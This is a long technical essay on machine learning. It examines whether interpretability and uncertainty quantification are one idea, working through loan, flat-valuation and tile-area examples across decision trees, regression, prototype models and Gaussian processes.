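Suppose one leaf holds 3 past borrowers and another holds 300, and all of them repaid. If the tree reports only the share who repaid, it gives 100 per cent for both leaves. The counts allow a better estimate. Let θ be the true repayment rate among people who belong in a leaf, and suppose that before we see any records, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). The chance that n borrowers all repay is θⁿ, so by Bayes' rule, once they have all repaid, the plausibility of each value of θ is proportional to θⁿ. The probability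 that θ lies below t is then t^(n+1). Cutting off 2.5 per cent at each end leaves a 95 per cent interval from 0.025^(1/(n+1)) to 0.975^(1/(n+1)). The mean of this distribution is (n+1)/(n+2).

| Records in the leaf | Share who repaid | Mean of θ | 95% interval for θ | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.121 |
| 300 of 300 | 100% | 0.997 | 0.988 to 1.00 | 0.002 |

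The last column shows the entropy split in the same way as for the trick coin. With the counts, the leaf passes all four tests and gives a second-order prediction. The bank can check the intervals by following new borrowers in each leaf.

The interval depends on its assumptions, including the uniform prior, which matters a good deal for the small leaf. If the bank instead starts from a prior equivalent to having seen ten borrowers, eight of whom repaid, the mean for the small leaf rises from 0.80 to 0.85, while the mean for the large one barely moves. A more serious problem is that the algorithm searches for groups of borrowers with the same outcome, and the interval formula doesn't account for this search. If the true repayment rate is 0.8 everywhere, the chance that three borrowers picked at random all repaid is about half (0.8³ = 0.512), so an algorithm that may create small leaves will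 find many in which everyone repaid by luck. The bank can avoid this bias by counting repayments in records it didn't use to build the tree.

The counts also do not show whether an applicant resembles the borrowers in the leaf. A leaf for incomes above 60,000 has no upper limit, so someone who earns five million gets the same counts as someone who earns 61,000. Sokol and colleagues point out that a slight change to the model class, such as bounding a tree's boxes on every side, could drastically alter both its predictions and its uncertainty estimates. An applicant outside all the bounded boxes would belong to no leaf, so the designer would have to decide what the tree should output, and abstaining would be an obvious choice.

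### Logistic regression far from the data

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum, called the log-odds, into a probability. Suppose the bank's model uses only income, and the log-odds of repayment are −2 + 0.05 × (income in thousands). At an income of 40,000 the log-odds are 0 and the probability of repayment is 0.5, the decision boundary. At 80,000 the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88.

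If every past borrower earned between 20,000 and 80,000, the bank has no evidence about an applicant who earns 400,000. Yet the formula gives log-odds of 18, which means a probability of default of about 1 in 66 million. Sokol and colleagues describe linear models as having a built-in assumption that predictions are more certain the farther a point lies from the boundary, even where there are few or no data.

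The weight of 0.05 is itself an estimate, but taking its margin of error into account helps little. Suppose the data are consistent with any weight between 0.03 and 0.07, and fix the log-odds at an income of 50,000 as 0.5. With the lowest weight, the log-odds at 400,000 are 0.5 + 350 × 0.03 = 11, and the probability of default is still only about 1 in 60,000. The predicted probability varies with the weight, but for every weight in the range, this applicant is predicted to be safer than anyone the bank has ever lent to.

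The probability is a good sign of ambiguity, because it is close to 0.5 where repayers and defaulters overlap and the bank can check it against outcomes. For novelty, it fails even on the loose reading and can be worse than no sign, because it ranks the applicant the bank knows least about as the most certain case. A calibration check on borrowers with ordinary incomes wouldn't reveal this problem.

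### Adding a background class

In *Background Check*, Perello-Nieto, Silva Filho and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy that works with classifiers in general. Their method compares the training data, or foreground, with a background that represents everything else, so that the classifier's output also reflects how much a new input differs from the training data. They derive the method from first principles, consider four possible relationships between the foreground and background distributions, and use it for abstaining, identifying outliers and improving confidence estimates.

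A simplified version shows how an extra class lowers confidence away from the data. Let F(x) be the density of the training data (the foreground) around an applicant x, and let B(x) be the density that the designer assumes for the background. If the applicant is equally likely beforehand to belong to either group, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the applicant belongs to the foreground is F(x) / (F(x) + B(x)). The designer multiplies the model's probabilities by this number and assigns the remaining probability to the background class.

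At an income of 60,000, the logistic regression gives a repayment probability of 0.73. If the training data are 49 times as dense there as the background, the applicant belongs to the foreground with probability 0.98. The output then changes little, to 0.72 for repayment, 0.26 for default and 0.02 for background. At 400,000, if the background is 99 times as dense as the training data, the output becomes 0.01 for repayment, almost 0 for default and 0.99 for background. The bank can have the model abstain in this case.

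Sokol and colleagues object to this kind of repair because the background class is added to the model later. They argue that it introduces an asymmetry between the model's assumptions and the properties of the final predictions. This may be undesirable if another task uses those predictions, and it suggests that the designer should have chosen a different model class. They illustrate the effect with counterfactual explanations. For a plain linear model, the best route to a different decision crosses the boundary at right angles. With a background class, the route bends because it also has to stay near the training data.

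The bent route could equally support the background class, because advice that keeps an applicant close to the circumstances of real borrowers is more realistic. Adding the class later does not matter in itself, since building the same function in one step would give identical predictions. The remaining objection is that the two parts may rest on incompatible beliefs. The straight line implies that the trend in income continues indefinitely, while the background class implies that nobody should rely on that trend beyond the data. A designer who believes only the second could reply that the line was meant to hold only within the observed range, which is how most people use linear models.

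The origin test then depends on what counts as the model, because the combined model produces the warning but the logistic regression alone doesn't. Whether the combined model is still transparent depends on F and B. With one feature, anyone can look at a histogram of past incomes and see why the warning appeared, but a density over fifty features is hard to estimate and even more difficult to interpret.

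### Linear regression and its prediction variance

In linear regression, which predicts a quantity rather than a class, uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and no extra class is necessary. Suppose the bank values flats offered as collateral by fitting a straight line to the prices of n flats of known floor area. If the true relationship is a straight line with independent errors of equal variance σ², the variance of the prediction error for a new flat of area x₀ is

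σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where xᵢ are the areas of the flats in the data and x̄ is their average.

The 1 stands for the ordinary variation in price between flats of the same size, which is aleatoric. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the average flat size, and the last term comes from uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope barely affects predictions for flats close to the average size, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from that average.

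The last two terms together are the leverage of the new flat, a measure of how far its features lie from those of the other flats. Leverage depends only on the areas, so the bank can calculate it before anyone has valued the new flat. With several features, the leverage becomes x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, where x₀ lists the new flat's features (with a 1 for the intercept) and X is the table of features in the data. A flat can then have high leverage because its combination of features is unusual, even if each feature is common.

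Suppose the bank has 100 flats with an average area of 70 square metres and a standard deviation of 15, and that σ is 20,000. The sum in the denominator is then 100 × 15² = 22,500.

| Flats in the data | Area of the new flat | Leverage | Standard deviation of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 m² | 0.01 | 20,100 |
| 100 | 100 m² | 0.05 | 20,500 |
| 100 | 370 m² | 4.01 | 44,800 |
| 10,000 | 370 m² | 0.04 | 20,400 |

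With 100 flats, the bank can see from the formula that its prediction for the 370-square-metre flat is less reliable, because the standard deviation more than doubles. The formula gives the uncertainty as a number that a reader can trace to its terms, and it separates the aleatoric part, σ², from the epistemic part, σ² times the leverage. The bank can check the uncertainty by counting how many later sale prices fall within the predicted ranges. If any transparent model quantifies uncertainty, this one does, even on the strict reading.

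The last row shows a weakness: with 10,000 flats of ordinary size, the warning disappears, although the bank still has no data on flats anywhere near 370 square metres. More ordinary flats fix the slope precisely, but they don't help the bank tell whether very large flats follow the same line. The formula assumes a straight line, so it leaves out any error from misspecification.

A reader who has only the line's intercept and slope can't calculate the variance either, because the calculation also needs σ, n, x̄ and the sum of squares. Those values come from the fit and can't be recovered from the line alone.

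### Prototype models that abstain

A nearest-neighbour model predicts by finding the past cases most similar to the new one and copying their outcome. For these models, *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes simple measures of certainty based on the neighbours, where a prediction is more certain if they all belong to the same class. *ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) applies a similar idea to neural networks. Its system bases each decision on a few relevant training examples, called prototypes, and derives its confidence from how much their labels disagree.

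Disagreement reveals ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones. The beekeeper's five nearest neighbours might all be salaried employees who repaid. They would then agree perfectly, even though none of them is like the beekeeper. To detect this, the model has to measure how close the nearest match is.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier designed to abstain when it finds none of its learned prototypes in an image. A neural network divides the image into small patches and estimates which prototype, such as a particular kind of ear, each patch shows. For each prototype, the classifier takes the highest value across all patches as a presence score between 0 and 1. A class's score is the sum of its prototypes' presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. If a dog breed has weights of 2 and 3 on two prototypes with presence scores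 of 0.9 and 0.8, it scores 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.2. A reader can redo this sum by hand, and a typical prediction on pet photographs involves only about four prototypes.

If an image contains none of PIP-Net's prototypes, every class scores close to zero. Nauta and colleagues treat this output as equivalent to "I haven't seen this before". An ordinary classifier can't give it, because its last step, the softmax, rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. In their example, weak scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 become 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29, which don't show whether the image was unfamiliar or ambiguous. PIP-Net uses the softmax only in training, after passing each score s through log(s² + 1), which leaves a score of zero at zero. At test time it reports the unscaled scores, so an image with both a cat and a dog can score high for two classes, while an unfamiliar one scores low for all.

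Nauta and colleagues trained the system on photographs of pets (37 breeds), birds (200 species) or cars (196 models). They set a threshold for each class so that the system accepted 95 per cent of images from its own domain, and then measured how many images from the other domains it wrongly accepted.

| Trained on | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
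| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These results show that a largely readable model can reject most unfamiliar images. They also suggest that unfamiliar images are harder to reject the more they resemble familiar ones, since the pet model accepted birds far more often than cars. An unknown breed of dog would presumably be even harder to reject.

Recognising unfamiliar images also differs from predicting mistakes. The more accurate version of PIP-Net classified 92 per cent of pet images correctly, so it was wrong on about 8 in 100. The thresholds reject only 5 in 100 pet images. Even if all 5 were mistakes, about 3 mistakes would remain among the accepted images. PIP-Net's abstentions satisfy the loose reading for novelty, but they do not satisfy the strict one, because a class score of 4.2 is not a probability.

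PIP-Net's abstentions also depend on the neural network that detects which prototypes are present, and that network is not interpretable. *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (2024) describes a failure called feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones in its internal representation. A system that measures distance in that representation would find a close match for an image unlike anything in its training data. Some methods add a penalty during training to prevent this.

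*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found that only 4 of its 101 core studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. In 98 of the 101, each prototype is a single point, so the distance to it does not account for how much the class varies. A scan two units from a prototype may be normal if the class typically varies by two units, but very unusual if it varies by half a unit. The other three studies represent prototypes as probability distributions, but according to the survey, this alone does not give calibrated uncertainty. The survey leaves open whether interpretable prototype models can abstain on unfamiliar scans without worsening their explanations.

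### The model's awareness or the reader's

Researchers often call models that estimate their own uncertainty "uncertainty-aware". The rule list makes no such estimate, so the reader has to judge its uncertainty. This fits the second principle of Rudin and colleagues, that interpretable models leave the decision about trust to people. Someone deciding whether to trust an opaque model has much less information, so they will find it much harder to detect whether the model might fail outside its dataset.

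The two banks with identical rule lists are perhaps the best argument that the awareness of unreliability belongs to the reader. Their models are the same function, so any knowledge that one is less reliable must come from outside it. Readers also differ in what they know. An officer who used to lend to farmers may spot the problem with the beekeeper, while a new colleague reading the same three rules sees nothing wrong. When a bank decides thousands of applications an hour, nobody reads the rules for most of them.

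Readers can also fail to understand the parts they would have to judge. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examined prototypes learned by several systems and found that many were hard to identify on their own. One prototype for the western grebe, a water bird, was hardly understandable. If readers can't tell what a prototype shows, they can't judge whether it matches a new image well.

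The opposite argument is that some models produce the sign without a reader. PIP-Net's scores fall to near zero whether or not anyone looks at them, and the variance formula gives a wider range for the 370-square-metre flat even if nobody knows about large flats. PIP-Net's abstention also comes from the same design that makes it readable. Nauta and colleagues kept absent prototypes at exactly zero so that the scores would work as a simple scoring sheet, and the system abstains when that sheet is empty.

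A sign of unreliability should pass the origin test if a fixed procedure can derive it from the model and the stored results of its training, with no further judgement about the case at hand. A person still has to choose a prior for the leaf, apply the variance formula or set PIP-Net's thresholds, but the standard methods also require such steps. No member of an ensemble outputs the epistemic uncertainty, so an engineer has to compare the members and calculate the entropies. If needing these steps disqualified a sign, ensembles would fail too, and almost nobody would accept a definition of uncertainty quantification that excludes them. The leaf's interval and the regression's variance pass the test, and so does PIP-Net's abstention once someone has set the thresholds. The officer's worry about the beekeeper fails because no procedure applied to the three rules would produce it.

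The bank can, however, build the officer's worry into the model. Because the bank can read the rule list, it can add a rule at the top that refers every self-employed applicant to a human. The model then abstains on the next beekeeper no matter which officer is on duty, and the bank can check whether the original three rules would have been wrong about self-employed applicants more often than about others. The new rule still gives no probability of error, so it counts as uncertainty quantification only on the loose reading.

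## The argument that the two are views of one idea

Because a transparent model's signs of unreliability count as uncertainty quantification in some cases and not in others, they are a poor basis for the one-idea claim. Sokol and colleagues base it on the assumptions that a designer makes in choosing a model class. They first made the argument in February 2025, when the paper had only two authors, Sokol and Hüllermeier, and kept it in the later version with Thies. It takes up a few paragraphs of prose, which seem to contain four premises:

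1. Uncertainty estimates depend on the assumed model class.
2. Ante hoc interpretability makes the assumptions about the model class explicit.
3. Uncertainty estimates that someone adds to a finished model may not fit its assumptions, just as a post hoc explanation may not describe what the model computes.
4. Good uncertainty estimates make a model easier to understand.

They conclude that interpretability and uncertainty quantification are "different views of the same underlying idea", that interpretability is "necessary for a strong notion" of uncertainty quantification, and that uncertainty quantification improves interpretability.

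The two versions differ on which idea is necessary for the other. Both say that "the former" is necessary for a strong notion of "the latter", but the February version mentions uncertainty first and the later one mentions interpretability first. Read literally, the February version makes uncertainty quantification necessary for a strong notion of interpretability, and the later version reverses this. The change may be an accident of editing, but the two claims need different evidence. A readable model without uncertainty estimates, for example, would be evidence against only the February claim.

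### The same data with a different model class

A small example confirms the first premise. Suppose the bank has records of six borrowers. Those with incomes of 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 defaulted, and those with incomes of 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 repaid. A new applicant earns 400,000.

If the model class is linear, the model computes a score a + b × income and predicts repayment when the score is positive. Every such score that fits the six records changes sign once, somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000, so it is still positive at 400,000 and predicts repayment. If the class is quadratic, the score can include a term c × income² and change sign twice. A score that is positive only between 40,000 and 100,000 fits the records perfectly and predicts that the new applicant will default. Another that is positive between 40,000 and a million also fits them perfectly and predicts repayment.

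Five linear models in an ensemble would all make the same prediction, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty would be 0. If three of five quadratic models predicted repayment and two predicted default, each with certainty, the average probability of repayment would be 0.6 and the total uncertainty would be 0.971 bits. All of it would be epistemic, because none of the individual predictions is uncertain.

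Sokol and colleagues make the same point with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's picture of straight and curved boundaries, and infer that more restrictive families of functions give lower uncertainty. This makes sense for epistemic uncertainty, because the quadratic scores include every linear score (when c is 0) and others that disagree with them. It isn't true of total uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues tested a logistic regression that was too restrictive for its problem, and its predictions were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted.

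The model class also affects where a model is uncertain, because certainty depends on distance from the boundary in a linear classifier and on the examples in each leaf in a decision tree. With the six borrowers, a logistic regression would give the applicant on 400,000 a probability of repaying close to 100 per cent. A tree that splits at 40,000 would put the applicant in a leaf where all three borrowers repaid, and with a uniform prior its estimate would be only 80 per cent. The estimates differ even though both models are transparent and fitted to the same data.

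### Assumptions that are explicit but impossible to follow

The second premise is partly right. A designer who chooses short decision trees states what kind of function the model will be, and anyone can check that the finished model is of that kind. But people can also state assumptions whose consequences nobody can follow.

Sokol drew a similar distinction in earlier work with Vogt. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) argues that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. They call even an enormous decision tree transparent, but people can interpret a tree only if it is small and they understand both how trees work and what the features mean. A linear model with few coefficients is also hard to interpret if its inputs are the internal features of another system rather than quantities such as income and debts.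 Even small trees can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to assume that the feature at a tree's first split was the most important, which is not always true.

A Gaussian process shows how far apart explicit assumptions and readable predictions can be. Gruber and colleagues describe it as a model in which outcomes vary normally around an unknown function μ(x). A formula called the kernel states how strongly the values of μ at two inputs are related, and this usually weakens with distance. Suppose the bank predicts from 40 features how much of a loan each borrower will pay back. A common choice of kernel is

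k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / (2ℓⱼ²))

where s sets how much μ varies overall, and ℓⱼ sets how far feature j has to change before two borrowers tell the bank little about each other. Together with the variance of the noise, σ², the assumptions fit on one line and contain 42 numbers. The variance that expresses uncertainty about μ for a new applicant x is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

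Here K holds the kernel values for every pair of past borrowers, k(x) holds those between the applicant and each past borrower, and I is the identity matrix. If the applicant is unlike every past borrower, k(x) is close to zero and the variance rises to s², its value before the bank had any data. The model therefore avoids logistic regression's false certainty far from the data. But its prediction is a weighted sum of all the past outcomes, so with 5,000 past borrowers, a loan officer who wanted to follow the calculation would have to invert a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix.

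The Gaussian process has explicit assumptions and produces its own uncertainty estimates, but nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions, so it counts against the claim that interpretability is necessary. A defender of the claim could reply that Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints, and that a kernel is such a constraint. The Gaussian process would then be interpretable and no longer a counterexample, but only because "interpretable" would no longer imply that people can follow the model.

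Interpretability also leaves out some of the assumptions that uncertainty quantification needs. Gruber and colleagues point out that choosing a loss function amounts to choosing a probability model. Least squares, for example, corresponds to normally distributed errors with the same variance everywhere. A prediction range for the bank's flat valuations depends both on the relationship being straight and on how much prices vary at each size, but a reader who sees the line's slope and intercept can't tell whether prices vary more among large flats than among small ones.

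### Estimates from outside the model

The third premise compares uncertainty estimates added later with post hoc explanations. Sokol and colleagues observe that programs that generate counterfactuals often use substitutes for uncertainty, such as the distance to the nearest training example, and that these can be incompatible with the model. For example, a decision tree gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, based on the same counts. A distance measure might rate one of those people as a doubtful case and another as a safe one, and an officer who took those ratings as a description of the tree would be mistaken.

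The distance measure may still be right about the applicant. The tree that splits at 40,000 treats incomes of 50,000 and 400,000 alike, and a warning that nobody in the records earns anything like 400,000 would be useful because the tree can't give it. A post hoc explanation is supposed to describe the model, so a mismatch with the model is an error. An uncertainty estimate is supposed to indicate how far the prediction may be from the truth, and if it shares all of the model's assumptions, it will miss the errors they cause.

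Some methods make use of this independence. *DEUP* (2021), by Lahlou and colleagues, estimates epistemic uncertainty as the gap between a model's expected loss and the loss of the best possible predictor. It trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on examples the first has not seen. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman write in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* that methods that predict a model's loss are robust to that model's bias but require training and maintaining a second model. Conformal prediction, which can add prediction ranges to any model, doesn't depend on the model's form either. The premise is therefore true if it means only that added estimates can mislead, but it doesn't follow that estimates from inside the model are more reliable.

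### From mutual support to a single idea

The fourth premise is plausible for many models. A leaf that shows "3 of 3 repaid" helps a reader understand the tree better than one that shows only "repaid". Sokol and colleagues tested uncertainty as a basis for counterfactual explanations and got competitive results. They acknowledge that uncertainty gives users more to take in, especially users without technical training, so whether it helps will depend on the audience.

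Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply the conclusion. They establish that interpretability and uncertainty quantification both depend on the choice of model class, and that each can improve the other. The same is true of interpretability and accuracy, which hardly anyone would call views of one idea. Accuracy also depends on the model class, and Rudin and colleagues report that people who can read a model find errors in the data and end up with a more accurate model.

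The conclusion requires an idea that determines both properties, and Sokol and colleagues propose the explicit statement of modelling assumptions. This doesn't seem to be enough. A short decision tree can be printed with or without the training counts in its leaves. The model class and the questions a reader follows to reach a prediction are the same in both printouts, but only the one with counts gives the reader any way to quantify uncertainty. The premises do support recommending that designers choose a model class deliberately and state their assumptions, because this would benefit both people who want explanations and people who want uncertainty estimates.

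### A straight line fitted to a curve

The dependence on model class also creates a problem for the claim that the two are views of one idea. If narrowing the class lowers the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a designer can report less uncertainty without improving the predictions.

Suppose x is the side of a square tile in metres and y is its area, so that y = x² exactly, with no noise. The sides in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line by least squares. As the data grow, the slope approaches

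Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/12) = 1

and the intercept approaches the mean of x² minus the mean of x, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is therefore y = x − 1/6. The gap between curve and line, x² − x + 1/6, averages zero, and its mean square is 1/180, so its standard deviation is about 0.075. A linear model has no term for curvature, so the analyst's software reports this gap as random noise in the areas of tiles.

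For a tile with a side of 3 metres, the line predicts an area of 2.83 square metres, but the true area is 9. The leverage at x = 3 is 1/n + 2.5²/(n/12) = 76/n, which gives the following estimates.

| Number of tiles | Reported epistemic standard deviation | Reported 95% range | True area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 | 2.64 to 3.03 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0065 | 2.69 to 2.98 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00065 | 2.69 to 2.98 | 9 |

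With more data, the model becomes almost certain of an answer that is wrong by more than 80 of its own standard deviations. Gruber and colleagues explain that, under fairly general conditions, a maximum-likelihood fit converges to the member of the model class closest to the truth, even if the truth is outside the class. They rightly count this in favour of likelihood methods, but here the estimate converges to the best straight line rather than to the area of a tile.

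*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) shows the same effect with Bayesian methods. The data follow a sine wave, and the model is a straight line with Gaussian noise. As the sample grows from 15 to 50 to 250 points, the posterior concentrates more tightly around the wrong model.

The usual formula is also slightly wrong here. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) attributes part of the variance of linear predictions to the random choice of inputs, which matters when the task is misspecified. Even without noise, a sample with many large tiles produces a steeper line than one with many small tiles. Allowing for this raises the epistemic standard deviation for 10,000 tiles from 0.0065 to about 0.008, which is still negligible compared with an error of 6.17.

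A check on ordinary tiles might not reveal the problem either. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* recommends looking for poor coverage (too many outcomes outside the predicted ranges) and for asymmetric residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. Between 0 and 1, the line's 95 per cent ranges contain about 96 per cent of the true areas, so coverage looks excellent. The residuals do show a pattern, since the line is too high for sides between about 0.21 and 0.79 and too low for all others. Every area outside the ranges belongs to a very small or very large tile.

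### Narrower classes compared with wider ones

To compare the line with more flexible classes, suppose someone measures the areas of 10,000 tiles with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.075. The table gives the result from each class for the tile with a side of 3 metres.

| Model class | Prediction | Reported noise (true value 0.075) | Reported epistemic standard deviation | Typical actual error |
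|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2.83 | 0.106 | 0.009 | 6.17 |
| Quadratics | about 9 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cubics | about 9 | 0.075 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The straight line has the lowest reported epistemic uncertainty and by far the largest error. Its noise estimate is also too high, because it includes the curvature as measurement error. Quadratics and cubics both contain the true relationship, so their reported uncertainty matches their actual error. Comparing these two supports Sokol and colleagues, because the quadratics, the narrower class, have lower reported uncertainty and their error is also lower. Restricting a model class helps when the restriction is true, but the reported uncertainty doesn't depend on whether it is true.

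The line's estimate of 0.009 measures uncertainty about which straight line is best, and with 10,000 tiles there is very little, so the estimate is arguably correct. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) leaves open whether epistemic uncertainty should also include misspecification. If it should not, the estimate is accurate, but a small estimate no longer means that the model's prediction for the tile is reliable. According to the same paper, a new model class may be further from the truth than the old one, and variance grows as the class expands, so a designer can't solve the problem just by choosing the most flexible class.

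### Noise, bias and variance

Jiménez and colleagues turn this into a general criticism of the methods that split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They start from the classical split of expected error. For squared error, it is

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the aleatoric part. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of models trained on many data sets, and variance is how much those predictions differ. Jiménez and colleagues use a version of the split that also covers other ways of scoring probabilistic predictions. They count both bias and variance as epistemic uncertainty, but argue that the usual estimates include only variance. For the straight line at x = 3, the noise is about 0.006, the variance about 0.0001 and the squared bias about 38.

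The missing bias also affects the aleatoric estimate. Many neural networks predict a mean and a variance for each input, and learn both from the observed errors. Jiménez and colleagues show, following earlier work by Zhang and others, that the expected value of the learned variance at x is

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x)

where f is the true average outcome, f̂ is the network's prediction of it and σ² is the true noise. Any systematic mistake in f̂ is added to the noise, just as the curvature was in the tile example. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the members agree and the epistemic estimate stays low.

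They demonstrate this on artificial data with a known true function. For x below 0.4, the function oscillates rapidly and there is hardly any noise. Above 0.4, the function is smooth and the noise is large. A good method should report mainly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mainly aleatoric uncertainty above it. Below 0.4, an ensemble of neural networks missed the oscillations, attributed them to noise and gave low epistemic uncertainty. With 100 training examples, its average bias there was 0.147, while its epistemic standard deviation was about 0.08 (a variance of 0.007). With 500 examples, the bias was still 0.100 and the epistemic standard deviation had fallen to about 0.06. More data improved the noise estimates above 0.4 but didn't correct those below it.

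The Gaussian process in the same experiment had an even larger bias of 0.194 with 100 examples and an epistemic variance of only 0.008. A model that people cannot read can therefore still quantify its own uncertainty, though it may do so badly. One Bayesian method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, did not understate its uncertainty. It reported an epistemic variance above 2 with a bias of about 0.18, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute high epistemic estimates of this kind to a failure to learn the function. They also tested the methods on New York taxi journeys, using models trained on 1 per cent of 1.2 million records. Because the true noise is unknown, they compared these models' noise estimates with estimates from models trained on all the records. The two sets of estimates again differed most where the models were most biased.

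This criticism is aimed mainly at neural networks, so the problem isn't limited to simple models. Jiménez and colleagues divide bias into two parts. Approximation error arises when the truth is outside the model class, as with the straight line. In principle it vanishes for networks flexible enough to approximate any function. Estimation bias remains because engineers have to train networks on limited data and use regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting every detail. Gruber and colleagues add that even unlimited flexibility removes model uncertainty only if all the relevant features are available and measured without error, which in many applications they are not.

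The argument also draws on regularisation. Sokol and colleagues remark that a popular way to reduce the epistemic uncertainty of very flexible models is to regularise their form strongly, and that this "bears the hallmarks" of ante hoc interpretability. Strong regularisation and ante hoc interpretability do both restrict the form a model can take. But according to Jiménez and colleagues, regularisation reduces variance and increases bias. A regularised model's estimated epistemic uncertainty may therefore be lower partly because some of its error has moved into bias, which the estimate leaves out.

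Ensembles have a further limitation that matters for transparent models. Jiménez and colleagues found that an ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting points captures the variation from training but not the variation that different data would have caused. Least squares has no random starting point, so five lines fitted to the same tiles would be identical, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

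### What a reader can see

Defenders of transparent models can reply that the straight-line model's flaw is visible in its equation. Anyone who knows what an area is can read "area = side − 1/6" and see that the model wrongly assumes a straight-line relationship. The equation even gives negative areas for tiles with sides shorter than about 17 centimetres. A neural network trained on the same tiles might be just as wrong at 3 metres, but it would have no such equation in which a reader could see the mistake.

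This is an advantage, and it fits what Jiménez and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses. They advise assessing bias separately, through held-out data or domain expertise, and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. Held-out tiles with sides below 1 metre would reveal little about a tile with 3-metre sides, so domain expertise matters more here, and experts can apply it more easily to a model they can read.

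However, the advantage depends on what the reader knows. Most people know how the area of a square relates to its side, but few know whether the chance of default should fall in a straight line, level off or rise again at very high incomes. Most loan officers would see the assumption without being able to judge it. Readers also can't tell from the line's two coefficients that the data stop at 1 metre. When reading the model does help, it is because the reader knows something that the uncertainty estimate leaves out. This is a reason to want both interpretability and uncertainty quantification, which fits the claim that they complement each other.

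There is also a technical reply, which keeps the model class but changes the estimation method. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes a posterior that, when no single line fits, can keep its weight spread over several lines if a mixture of them predicts the data better. It therefore still shows uncertainty where an ordinary posterior would concentrate on one wrong line. This qualifies the first premise, since two methods can give different uncertainty for the same model class and data. The method would be of limited help in the tile example. Even if it gave weight to every line that touches the curve between 0 and 1, the predictions for a side of 3 metres would range from 0 to 5, and the true area would still be outside that range.

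Sokol and colleagues concede that choosing the wrong model class is common in practice, and that reliable uncertainty quantification is difficult and sometimes impossible. The February version also says that inherently interpretable models lack methods for producing reliable estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If interpretability and uncertainty quantification were one idea in any strong sense, it would be odd for the most interpretable models to need separate methods for quantifying uncertainty. Their experiments used ensembles of 20 neural networks, a choice they attribute to practical constraints, so the results don't test whether a transparent model's uncertainty estimates are more reliable than an opaque model's.

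## The arguments that the two are different things

Eight years before Sokol and colleagues proposed the one-idea claim, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separated uncertainty from the problem that interpretability addresses. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that many systems need no explanation, such as those that sort letters by postcode, select advertisements or help aircraft avoid collisions. Either mistakes have minor consequences, or people have studied and tested the system enough to trust it. They argue that people need interpretability when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about.

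### A missile's location and a fair loan

Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty without incompleteness is a "fused" estimate of a missile's location, which combines several readings. The estimate may be uncertain, but people can quantify that uncertainty rigorously and reason about it formally. Suppose a radar puts the missile 1,000 metres along a line, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and a second sensor puts it at 1,050 metres, with a standard deviation of 40. If the sensors' errors are independent and average zero, the best weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The weights are 0.64 and 0.36, the fused estimate is 1,018 metres, and its standard deviation is

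√(1 / (1/30² + 1/40²)) = 24 metres

Someone planning an interception can use this to work out how wide a margin to allow, or how much a third sensor would help, without an explanation of the estimate.

If a bank's lending model follows an unfair rule, an explanation might reveal it, but a margin of error on the probability of default would not. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode completely, and that a system designed to protect certain groups may still have biases nobody considered in advance. Similarly, they note that a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment, and that a complex system may have more ways to fail than anyone can list.

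They restate the contrast as one between "quantified variance" and "unquantified bias". A small data set or a limited sensor produces variance that a formula can quantify. One example they give of bias is the effect of using domain knowledge to select a model. In the missile example, if both sensors are misaligned by 200 metres in the same direction, the fused estimate is off by 200 metres, but the formula still gives a standard deviation of 24 metres because it measures only the variance.

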